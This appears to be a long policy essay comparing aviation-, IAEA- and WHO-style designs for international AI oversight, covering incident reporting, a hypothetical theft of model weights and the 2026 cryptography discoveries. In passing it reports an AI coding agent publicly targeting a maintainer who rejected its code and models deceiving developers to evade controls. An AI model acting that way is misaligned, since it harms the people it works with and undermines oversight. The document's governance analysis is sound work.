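| An AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
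| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI | Escalate |
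| A network linked to Russian military intelligence planted propaganda for AI models to train on | Escalate |

The procedure escalated five of the ten incidents, raised an alert for two and discarded three. These figures do not measure accuracy, because Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents, applied their own framework's criteria and judged whether the results were right. They accept that other assessors might decide differently and suggest exercises with outsiders. The last two incidents in the table also overlap, so there were fewer than ten independent cases.

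Some results depended on judgement more than the flowchart suggests. The procedure escalated the Grok images and the psychological harm after the assessors had grouped many small events together. Yet the paper reports that neither case reached level four in any single category of harm, because the scale does not cover distress, dependence or loss of dignity well. Both scored three in several categories, and the framework has no rule for combining those scores.

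The discarded incidents show a difference from the WHO's approach. The ricin plot was excluded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, but under Annex 2 an unknown cause is a reason to look more closely. If hospitals in several countries suffered an unexplained wave of cyberattacks, an AI body would want to hear about it before anyone could prove that a model was responsible. AI might have helped to prevent the school shooting, though it did not cause it. An early-warning organisation would have good reason to study why a company allegedly saw a danger and told nobody.

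### Laws that wait for someone to get hurt

Two laws already require some AI developers to report incidents. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to warn the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". Gomez and colleagues examined both laws as they stood in April 2026 and found that in most cases developers have to report only after harm has occurred. On their reading of SB 53, a developer has to report stolen model weights only if the theft has led to death, injury or property damage.

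This is a poor rule for thefts. The developer may know that someone has copied the weights but cannot see what the thieves do with them. It also cannot see what follows if a model gives a user real help with a biological weapon, since any attack would happen elsewhere and perhaps months later. Gomez and Machado (2026) point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the chance to intervene may have passed by the time anyone confirms the harm. With questions like those in Annex 2, a government would have to report the theft of a dangerous model at once, because the event is unusual and the weights can cross a border within minutes.

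The laws have exceptions. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also agree to report serious security breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days. This fills part of the gap for those companies, but five days is longer than the WHO gives a government to report an outbreak.

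Gomez and colleagues also criticise thresholds that are hard to apply or set too high. The AI Act counts certain breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents, but an engineer looking at a log cannot easily tell whether one has occurred. SB 53's definition of catastrophe is precise, but they consider its threshold too high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They prefer the EU's rules for banks, which use several lower thresholds for a computer failure, such as whether it affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours or costs more than €100,000.

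Reporting before harm occurs would create more false alarms, and the paper does not estimate how many. If a developer's filters wrongly flagged one in ten million conversations as help with a weapon, a model with a billion conversations a day would generate 100 false reports daily. The WHO avoids this problem with short case definitions that laboratories can check. An AI body would need an equally narrow definition of weapons assistance, or its staff would soon stop reading the reports.

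### Harm that never starts or stops

Reporting rules are usually written for incidents that happen at a particular time, but at the peak of the Grok case, users were making about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might rank as a moderate harm, and SB 53's threshold applies to "a single incident", so a developer could assess the images one by one and never reach it. Grouping events with the same cause solves this problem, and EU banks already have to do so for related computer failures.

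Grouping does not help when the harm is continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among 1.5 million Claude conversations, Anthropic found that fewer than one in 1,000 had a serious potential for "disempowerment", in which people give up too much of their own judgement. Such problems, which Gomez and colleagues call "standing conditions", affect people in many countries every day, so a rule based on severity and spread would trigger either a permanent alarm or none at all.

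The WHO has had this problem too. It declared polio an international health emergency in 2014, and the declaration was still in force more than ten years later. The declaration has kept governments' attention on a disease that is close to eradication, but after so long it no longer works as an urgent warning.

Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and react when losses rise above an agreed level. An AI developer would measure how common a harm normally is and report an abnormal change. With 700 million weekly users, a rate of 0.07% means 490,000 people. If their cases were independent, chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 1,400, so even a rise to 0.071%, another 7,000 people, would stand out. The rise would be much harder to interpret, because the model might have become more harmful, or the company might have attracted different users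 or changed the program that detects signs of harm.

Developers would therefore have to agree on definitions first. OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures overlap but do not count the same thing, and both come from one-off studies instead of continuous monitoring. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* makes the related argument that incident databases are more useful when combined with data on how widely people use a system and what incentives they have to report. Without that data, an increase in reports could simply mean that more people were using AI.

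### A channel between Washington and Beijing

A global alarm would take years to negotiate, so some researchers want to begin with the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in 2026, China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes adding a voluntary channel for urgent technical warnings. Karson and Koh describe their recommendations as provisional.

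Existing hotlines between China and the United States have a poor record. Nobody answered calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese and an American aircraft collided in 2001. The defence ministries have a telephone link, but each side must give 48 hours' notice of a call, and China did not use it during disputes in 2022 and 2023. None of these channels has staff who understand AI well enough to judge a warning.

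Karson and Koh propose putting the new channel in civilian agencies and using it for routine exchanges, so that both sides know it works before a crisis. The State Department could run the American side with technical help from CAISI, and China's foreign ministry could run the Chinese side with help from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI there. Reporting would be voluntary. The channel would carry facts about accidents, stolen models and misuse by criminals or terrorists, and the governments would use other channels for accusations against each other.

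This limit is sensible but hard to apply in the first hours of an incident. If someone steals an American company's model weights, nobody may know whether the thief is a criminal or a Chinese agency. The US government would have to decide whether to warn China about a theft that China might have committed. Karson and Koh's channel would work best for incidents where both governments are clearly potential victims, such as a malfunctioning agent that attacks computers in several countries.

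*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* is more specific. It would ask governments to report within 48 hours if an AI system kills or seriously harms more than one person, causes more than $200,000 in losses, or disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. The financial threshold is 5,000 times lower than SB 53's and would catch many more incidents, perhaps too many for a channel between agency heads. The proposal still would not cover the theft of model weights before it caused damage.

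### Who sees the first case?

The WHO comparison is strongest on the need for early warning. Dangerous AI systems cross borders as viruses do, and an early warning gives other countries time to prepare. If one developer reported how intruders had broken in, others could check their own systems the same day. Speed matters even more than it does for disease, because the three days that the health regulations allow a government would be far too long for a cyberattack that spreads in hours.

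However, information about AI reaches governments by a different route. In Wuhan, doctors noticed the first cases and told local health officials, and a news story about one of the city's notices reached the WHO within a day. A theft of model weights may be visible only to the company they were stolen from. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers hold most of the early evidence and have the least reason to report it. An international rule addressed to states would achieve little unless each state also required its companies to report. Karson and Koh admit that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both the United States and China.

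The WHO's use of unofficial sources would be worth copying, but such sources would reveal only some kinds of AI incidents. Nine of the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues tested appear in a public database, so journalists and researchers can evidently find many of them. They and intelligence agencies exposed the Russian influence campaigns, which had left no sign in the developers' own systems. But a secret theft or a dangerous result in an internal test might never become public. Protecting employees who report such things would therefore matter more to an AI body than news monitoring does to the WHO.

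### The price of reporting

*Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* explains that a government must be both able to detect an outbreak and willing to report it. South Africa's experience shows why willingness can be the harder part. As the regulations required, it told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021. Within days, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice, and South Africa's tourist industry lost business.

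A country that reported an AI incident could face similar treatment. Other governments might ban the model or stop selling chips to a country that could not protect the model's weights. The developer could lose customers, and its report might show rivals how its systems work. Rules that protect people who report from punishment, like those for pilots, can prevent a fine but cannot stop a foreign government from imposing sanctions.

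The health regulations generally bar the WHO from circulating a government's notification to other states until certain conditions are met, such as a declared emergency or confirmed international spread. An AI body could likewise share the technical details of an attack while trying to keep the company's name secret. But the confidentiality that encourages governments to report also slowed the response to COVID-19 in 2020.

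### No laboratory test for a dangerous model

Chinese scientists had isolated the new coronavirus by 7 January 2020 and had a test for it three days later. Its genetic sequence became public on 11 January, so laboratories elsewhere could look for the virus without waiting for more information from China. When other laboratories can confirm an outbreak independently, the WHO can turn an uncertain report into a warning that other governments believe.

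AI has no equivalent. Investigators cannot reliably tell from malicious code whether a model or a person wrote it. Copying a model's weights does not change them, so the weights contain no evidence of theft. Other researchers can sometimes reproduce a model's behaviour, as AISI did when it restarted Mythos 5 from the same point, but they need access to the model and the records of what it did. Foreign governments would usually have to trust the developer or its government.

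States could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance that, in an emergency, a few government laboratories in different countries would receive the relevant records and access to the model. The developer's country would have to consent, so the arrangement would be weaker than a laboratory test that anyone can repeat. It would also do little for open-weight models that third parties have altered, because there may be no record of the changes.

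Even a confirmed warning would need to include advice on what governments should do. Health authorities can test patients, trace their contacts and isolate people who are infectious. In an AI emergency, a developer could switch off its model, and software companies could repair the flaws it was exploiting. If the model's weights were already public, governments could only protect likely targets and look for the people misusing it. The health regulations require every state to build its capacity to respond before an outbreak begins. States would need to prepare for AI emergencies in the same way, starting with a contact point staffed at all hours.

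## How the three designs would handle the same events

In December 2026, two companies announced that their models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, which gave governments a small rehearsal for an AI emergency. An aviation-type regulator, an IAEA-type inspectorate and a WHO-type warning service would each have handled that discovery differently. The theft of a frontier model's weights would test them in other ways.

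### Who knew about the weakness, and when

Websites, banks and messaging services rely on encryption that is secure because nobody knows how to solve certain mathematical problems quickly. A large quantum computer could break the most common methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so governments have been moving to "post-quantum" methods based on different mathematics. The move takes years because every organisation has to find and replace the old methods in its own software and equipment.

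On Wednesday 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA said in its announcement, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some systems in current use. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call that night. But on the same day the NSA and two other US offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

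Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's cybersecurity agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. On 3 December the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but refused to name the algorithms. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had been briefed.

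On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said each had found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates. Neither they nor the government would say which standards had the weaknesses, or whether the discoveries broke those standards or only weakened them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

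The US government therefore knew first, followed by at least one ally and some large companies. Most other people learned from a press release. Because the warnings were vague, Bitcoin plunged, rumours spread that banks would be vulnerable within days, and an American official had to tell people they did not need to hoard food.

The companies seem to have reported the weaknesses voluntarily. California's law would probably not have required it, because nobody had come to harm and no model had deceived its developer. Both companies had signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September, but *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the accord focuses on independent audits and internal controls. The companies' conduct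 is good evidence that some companies will report a discovery that makes them look capable and responsible, but much weaker evidence that a company would admit to losing its model weights.

### What each body would have known in December

A certifier would have acted too late, because it examines a model when the developer wants to release it, and these models were unreleased. Some American proposals go further. Anthropic's framework would let evaluators see a developer's most capable models, and ARI's plan covers models used only inside a company. Even so, a developer that publishes a risk report every six months could make such a discovery in the first month and not have to describe it for another five. An ICAO-type body would only check, at its next audit, whether the United States had an agency equipped to receive such a report.

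Certification also targets the model, but by December the danger came from a weakness the model had already found. Blocking the model's release would not remove the weakness, and the researchers would still know about it. A certifier could, however, refuse to approve a model that would help customers find the same weakness, and both companies say they are strengthening their safeguards to prevent this.

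The airworthiness directive might be the most useful thing to copy from aviation, but no authority can order every bank in the world to replace its encryption, and the deadlines vary widely. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. Britain kept its existing timetable, which sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

An IAEA-type inspectorate would probably have noticed nothing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) suggests that such work can take little computing. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, in 60 hours and for about $100,000 in usage costs. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, that would pay for about 550 chips for those 60 hours, roughly half the number at which Trager and colleagues would require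 a data centre to be licensed. The December discoveries may have cost far more, but an inspector on site still could not tell whether a model was attacking encryption or helping a student with algebra.

Only a WHO-type body would have had a right to know. Rules like Annex 2 would require governments to report serious and unexpected events that could affect every country, so the United States would have had to notify the body within three days of its officials learning of this one. The body could then have sent every government the same advice on the same day. It could not have forced the United States to name the algorithms, or forced anyone to replace them.

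### When a warning spreads the danger

Telling more people about an outbreak usually helps contain it, but a warning about a weakness in encryption would also reach some of the most likely attackers, because they are governments too. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. A spy agency that learned how to break the encryption could start decrypting its archive at once, while defenders would need years to replace the old encryption. A rival's mathematicians would know where to look even if they learned only the name of the algorithm. A rule that required the United States to share everything with almost 200 governments would increase the danger.

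The December arrangement had a smaller version of the same problem. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so the companies gave the secret to a government that could use it, and other countries have to trust that it won't.

A world body would also want to check the claim before alarming everyone. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a full attack is very easy to check if it runs within hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The discoverer can send the code to others, who run it to see whether it recovers the secret keys, but they can also start adapting it.

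For an attack of this kind, the body could instead create new pairs of keys, send the discoverer only the public half of each, and ask for the secret halves. Correct answers would show that the attack works, without revealing the method. This test would not work for a subtler weakness that only makes an attack faster in theory, so experts would have to study the argument itself, or at least check that a computer-verified proof had proved the right statement.

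The WHO and the IAEA have both handled dangerous knowledge. In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and an American advisory board asked journals to leave out the details. In February 2012 the WHO brought together experts, who favoured publishing the work in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a practical way to give the details only to those who needed them. Both papers appeared that year.

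The IAEA was stricter in 2004, when Libya gave up its nuclear programme and handed over drawings of a bomb. Agency experts from countries that already had nuclear weapons examined and sealed the drawings, and an aircraft took them to the United States. That worked because there was one set of papers and a few countries already knew what was in them. A new mathematical discovery meets neither condition, and another company's model might make it independently.

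An AI body could disclose a serious weakness in stages. All governments would learn at once that it existed and which systems to upgrade first. The software companies making the repairs would also learn which algorithms to replace, and only a few people would have the method of attack. Anthropic could publish its July attack on HAWK in full because no working system was at risk, and an international rule could allow full publication in such cases. Disclosure in stages would not remove the conflict between warning people and keeping the method secret, because useful advice about what to replace gives away part of the secret, while vague advice encourages rumours.

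### A stolen model running abroad

Suppose that on 1 March thieves break into an American developer's computers and copy a model with a trillion weights. By 2 March they have removed its safeguards and are running it on rented chips in another country. The developer notices the theft in its logs on 11 March.

The thieves would need only one server, because the model's one terabyte of weights would fit in the memory of eight 141-gigabyte chips. Inspectors would be unlikely to find that server. If someone had secretly diverted the eight chips from a data centre with 100,000, an inspector would have to check about 31,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the thieves had rented the server, no chips would be missing. Inspection would be more useful if the thieves wanted to run thousands of copies or train a more powerful successor, because they would then need far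 more chips.

The IAEA itself relies on reports when someone steals nuclear material. States have reported more than 4,000 incidents to its trafficking database since 1993, and a 1980 convention obliges its members to inform the countries concerned and help recover the material. Recovering stolen uranium removes the danger, but seizing a stolen AI model may not, because police cannot know how many other copies exist.

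An aviation-type system would help most before the theft. An international standard could specify how developers should protect their weights, and auditors could check that each national regulator enforced it. After the theft, the American regulator could fine the developer or hold back its next model, but it could not stop the thieves from running their copy. Jurisdictional certification would help if the host country belonged to the scheme, since its regulator would have the legal power to shut the thieves down. The regulator would still have to find them, which would be hard because thieves renting one server look much like any other customer.

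The American government would warn a WHO-type body by 14 March if officials learned of the theft on 11 March and used the full three days allowed. By then the stolen model would have been running for 12 days. A shorter deadline would help only a little, because most of the delay came before anyone noticed the theft. Still, the rule would be much better than California's, which, as Gomez and colleagues read it, applies only once a theft has caused harm.

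In this case a wide warning would do more good than harm. Cloud companies could search for the model, likely targets could repair their systems, and other developers could check for the same intruders. The warning might prompt criminals to look for a copy, but it would not give them one. Only the details of the break-in would need to stay secret until everyone had fixed the flaw.

The body could also ask the host country to investigate and reply within 24 hours, but it could not send in police. If the host government had ordered the theft, it would presumably deny everything.

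### The designs side by side

The table assumes that each new body would have roughly the powers of the body it is modeled on. The aviation column combines a national certifier with an international body that audits it.

| | Aviation type | IAEA type | WHO type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing regulated | Models, and the national agencies that approve them | Chips, data centres and large training runs | Events that could harm other countries |
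| Trigger | A request to release a model, or an audit that falls due | A scheduled visit, a gap in the accounts or a tip | A government learns of a serious or unusual event |
| Decision-maker | The national regulator | A board of governments, using inspectors' findings | The director-general, on experts' advice |
| Speed | Weeks or months for a model, years between audits | Usually weeks or months between visits | Up to three days for a notification, longer for a declaration |
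| Power to stop | The regulator can block a release or switch off a model on the developer's computers | None of its own | None |
| Sanction | Fines at home, exclusion from foreign markets | Loss of assistance, referral to the Security Council | None |
| Blind spot | Unreleased models and copies outside the developer's control | Small groups of chips, and what any chip is working on | Events that nobody has noticed or wants to report |

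Combining the three designs would cover more events but leave some gaps. No body built on any of them would have discovered either event itself, because the first evidence was inside a company. Once thieves had a copy, only the host country's police could have stopped them.

### Ho and colleagues' four institutions

Several scholars have therefore asked which functions belong in the same institution. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions and divides them among four possible institutions. Its 11 authors include staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

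- **A Commission on Frontier AI** would work out what experts agree on, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.
- **An Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its models are ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force.
- **A Frontier AI Collaborative** would acquire or build advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it, much as Gavi does with vaccines.
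- **An AI Safety Project** would bring researchers together to make AI safer, with large amounts of computing power, like the physics laboratory CERN.

Each group combines functions that support each other and that an existing organisation already performs. The groups are separate because each institution would face different problems. The Commission's scientists would need protection from politicians, who might want to change findings that hurt their country's industry. The Collaborative would spread a technology that the Governance Organization might want to restrict. Researchers in the Safety Project would need access to advanced models and could copy the weights, so the project might have to limit its membership. The Commission, by contrast, would be more credible with members from every region.

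Ho and colleagues do not argue that their grouping is the most promising one, and they call the Commission and the Safety Project an obvious pair to combine.

Ho and colleagues' plan puts aviation-type standards and IAEA-type monitoring in the same organisation, which makes sense because auditors learn which standards don't work. But none of the eight functions is to receive urgent warnings or coordinate an emergency response, so neither the cryptography discovery nor the stolen model has an obvious place in the plan. The Collaborative comes closest to filling this gap, since it could use its own AI to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It would also give thieves another place to steal a powerful model from, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that such systems would be hard to secure.

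### One central platform or several bodies

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes a more centralised plan. It came from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of a Chinese government event. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. It first appeared in November 2025 and came out again as a research paper a year later.

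The proposed platform would sit under the United Nations, with a mandate from the General Assembly. It would coordinate the UN bodies that already work on AI, set standards and have some power to oversee how states apply them. States would gradually accept binding duties through conventions. The platform would borrow ICAO's system of standards, the climate panel's scientific assessments, the emergency procedures of the International Health Regulations, and states' reviews of each other's nuclear safety reports.

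Some of these precedents are weaker than the plan requires. The plan calls for a way to suspend risky experiments, halt the use of a model and freeze funds in an emergency, but the precedent it cites is the WHO's emergency committee, which can only advise. It also cites the World Trade Organization as an example of enforceable dispute settlement, although the WTO's appeals court has not heard a case for years.

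Another of its precedents, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, would be more useful against thieves. Its members keep contact points open around the clock and help each other preserve electronic evidence. But neither China nor Russia has joined it.

The best argument for a central body is that most countries are absent from the existing ones. The World Internet Conference cites a UN finding that seven of the 193 member states had taken part in all seven major AI governance initiatives, while 118 had taken part in none. Those 118 would have had little chance of an early briefing in December. A small country also cannot afford to send experts to five organisations, and rival bodies may give it conflicting advice.

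However, the functions of a central body could all fail together. When the United States left the WHO, it remained in ICAO and the IAEA. If one AI organisation handled warnings, inspections and access to technology, a government angry about the inspections might leave and stop sharing warnings too. A body that included every state would also be slow to agree on standards and bad at keeping secrets. Ho and colleagues expect urgent risks to need smaller groups at first, though they warn that such groups may find it harder to bring in other countries later.

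The nuclear and aviation systems each divide the work among organisations with different members and powers, so they offer less support for a single body than their admirers assume. The IAEA inspects nuclear material, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates export controls and another organisation in Vienna monitors nuclear tests. ICAO audits states but leaves the penalties to governments.

The two events do support having one place to call. A company should not have to work out whether a problem is an accident, a crime or espionage before reporting it. A single contact point could pass the report to the right organisation, even if several organisations did the rest of the work.

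### Functions that conflict

An organisation that promotes a technology may regulate it too leniently. Until the mid-1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress split it up after critics complained that the two jobs conflicted. The FAA had a duty to promote aviation until 1996, when Congress removed that duty after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people. Altman's forum of July 2026 would combine the same two jobs.

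The IAEA still provides technical help and carries out inspections. Separating the two completely would weaken its bargain, in which countries accept inspections in return for help. As a compromise, an AI body could have one office distribute AI and another decide whether a country qualifies to receive it, with separate budgets and managers.

Confidential reporting and punishment are harder to combine, which is why NASA, rather than the FAA, collects American pilots' reports. A developer that had lost control of its model weights would be as reluctant as a pilot to report to an agency that could punish it, in this case by blocking its next model. But complete immunity would protect companies that had ignored basic security. An AI body could make exceptions, as NASA does for crimes and accidents, but it would need to write down its own before the first report arrived.

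Investigators also need independence from regulators, whom they may have to criticise. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation for this reason in 1974. Likewise, an agency that breaks foreign encryption is a poor choice to receive reports of weak encryption, at least if other countries are supposed to trust it. A civilian contact point would help, but it would need advice from the spy agencies' mathematicians, who would then know about the weakness too.

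Early warning can also conflict with inspection. A government would have a reason to delay reporting an accident if the report could be used to justify a surprise inspection. States could agree that a prompt and complete voluntary report would not by itself lead to an inspection. They would still have to decide how much to tell the inspectors, who might otherwise visit a data centre without knowing that thieves had used it the week before.

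## Why states joined these bodies, and who would join one for AI

An AI organisation with well-chosen functions would still achieve little if the countries that build the most capable models stayed out. ICAO, the IAEA and the WHO each gave governments something they could not easily get alone, but none had every major power as an active member in its early decades. For example, the Soviet Union joined ICAO only in 1970, and the People's Republic of China joined the IAEA only in 1984.

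### What membership bought

In 1944 the United States built most of the world's transport aircraft, while Britain and its empire controlled many of the airfields that long-distance flights needed. The Americans wanted airlines to choose their own routes, and the British wanted an international authority to share the routes out. The Chicago conference that year did not settle the argument, so an airline still needs permission from each country it serves on a regular schedule. Members did get equal treatment, since each must open its public airports to other members' aircraft on the same terms as to its own, and must normally recognise their certificates. A companion agreement lets airlines fly over the countries that have joined it and land there to refuel. Governments then traded routes in pairs, and many copied a deal that Britain and the United States made in Bermuda in 1946.

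Britain and the United States each had something the other needed. Only a few countries have that kind of leverage over AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips are made in Taiwan.

The IAEA began as an offer of technology. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful use. Countries that took the agency's help accepted checks on what they received. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also offered limits on rivals, since a state that gave up nuclear weapons could expect its neighbours to do the same under inspection. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, a promise that many other members think they have broken.

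For some governments, the limits on rivals mattered more than the help. Argentina and Brazil had each run nuclear programmes that worried the other. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other, and by 1998 both had joined the treaty. Suppliers could also use their technology as leverage. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, after Canada made ratification a condition of supplying it with a reactor. But civilian help sometimes gave countries the means to build a bomb. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI body that rewarded members with powerful models would run a similar risk.

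WHO members get warnings, expert advice and help during epidemics. Poor countries gain most from the help, and rich ones gain from hearing about outbreaks before the disease reaches them. This exchange broke down in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO members agreed that vaccine makers using the organisation's flu laboratories should help fund those laboratories and commit to supplying some of their products in a pandemic. A country that reported an AI attack might expect help in repairing its systems, and would have little to gain from reporting without it.

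### Quick to open, slow to gain powers

Governments opened all three organisations within four years of the first proposal. The powers that people now want to copy took much longer.

| | First proposed | Opened | Power now cited as a model | Years from proposal to power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | 1944 | 1947 | Compulsory safety audits of member states (1999) | 55 |
| IAEA | 1953 | 1957 | Inspection of all civilian nuclear material in states that gave up the bomb (1972) | 19 |
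| IAEA | 1953 | 1957 | Wider access to look for undeclared work (1997) | 44 |
| WHO | 1945 | 1948 | Duty to report any possible international health emergency (2007) | 62 |

The organisations did useful work in the meantime. ICAO adopted its first standards in 1948, and from 1952 the WHO's members had to report cases of a short list of diseases.

Disasters sped up several of the later changes. A reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, and by 26 September governments had written a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which took effect a month later. They could move quickly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before. WHO members had asked for new health regulations in 1995 but made slow progress until SARS spread in 2003, and they adopted the new text two years later. In both cases, much of the preparation was done before the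 crisis, and supporters of an AI body could likewise draft notification rules now.

Even after a disaster, new rules can take years to come into force. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. ICAO's members agreed the next year to write a ban on such attacks into the Chicago Convention, but the amendment needed 102 ratifications and took effect only in 1998.

### The Baruch Plan

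In March 1946 a committee advising the US State Department concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from using nuclear plants to make bombs. It proposed an international authority that would control uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the idea to the United Nations. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working.

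Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban and destroy the bombs before they discussed controls. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and the talks produced no agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

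Historians disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. Some blame its terms, which would have opened the Soviet Union to foreign inspectors while the Americans still had the only bombs. Others doubt that Washington wanted a deal. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, and Truman told Baruch not to give up the weapon until other countries could not build one. Another explanation is that Stalin would have refused any terms, since in August 1945 he had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

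The evidence of Stalin's determination is strong, but the explanations are compatible, because harsh terms also gave him an easy reason to refuse. The explanations lead to different advice for AI. If the order of concessions was the problem, the United States should accept checks on its own developers at the same time as everyone else. If Stalin would have refused any terms, diplomats should look for a narrower agreement that both rivals want for their own reasons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was such an agreement. By the 1960s both superpowers had large arsenals and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, so they drafted much of the treaty together.

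Equal concessions would be hard to obtain now. In his September speech rejecting global regulation, President Trump said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, according to ABC News.

### Offers and refusals in 2026

At the G7 lunch on 17 June, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) points out that the companies would benefit commercially from a single set of rules. It recommends that governments accept the offer only if they and civil society help to write the standards and compliance is compulsory.

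Brookings cites two financial bodies as precedents, the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Central bankers founded the Basel Committee in 1974, though Brookings wrongly says that G7 leaders created it after the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is still useful because national regulators enforce the committee's rules on how much capital banks must hold. But Brookings also wants AI standards to cover competition, including how large companies treat smaller developers that rely on their models. That would make agreement harder, since a government might accept a common test for biological risks and still reject international rules on competition.

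France convened the Security Council session on AI on 23 September. Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing those reports. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. These requests mostly resemble the work of ICAO and the WHO, and are much more modest than what OpenAI asked for in 2023.

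Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and said that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. All three countries can veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council is unlikely to create a strong AI body soon.

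Smaller countries are keener on international oversight. More than 20 leaders, including figures from Finland and Norway, called that week for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). A few days earlier, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, had argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. These precedents are a good answer to anyone who calls international control impossible, but the nuclear and health systems took decades to gain their present powers, and states accepted them in return for benefits that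 an AI body would have to match.

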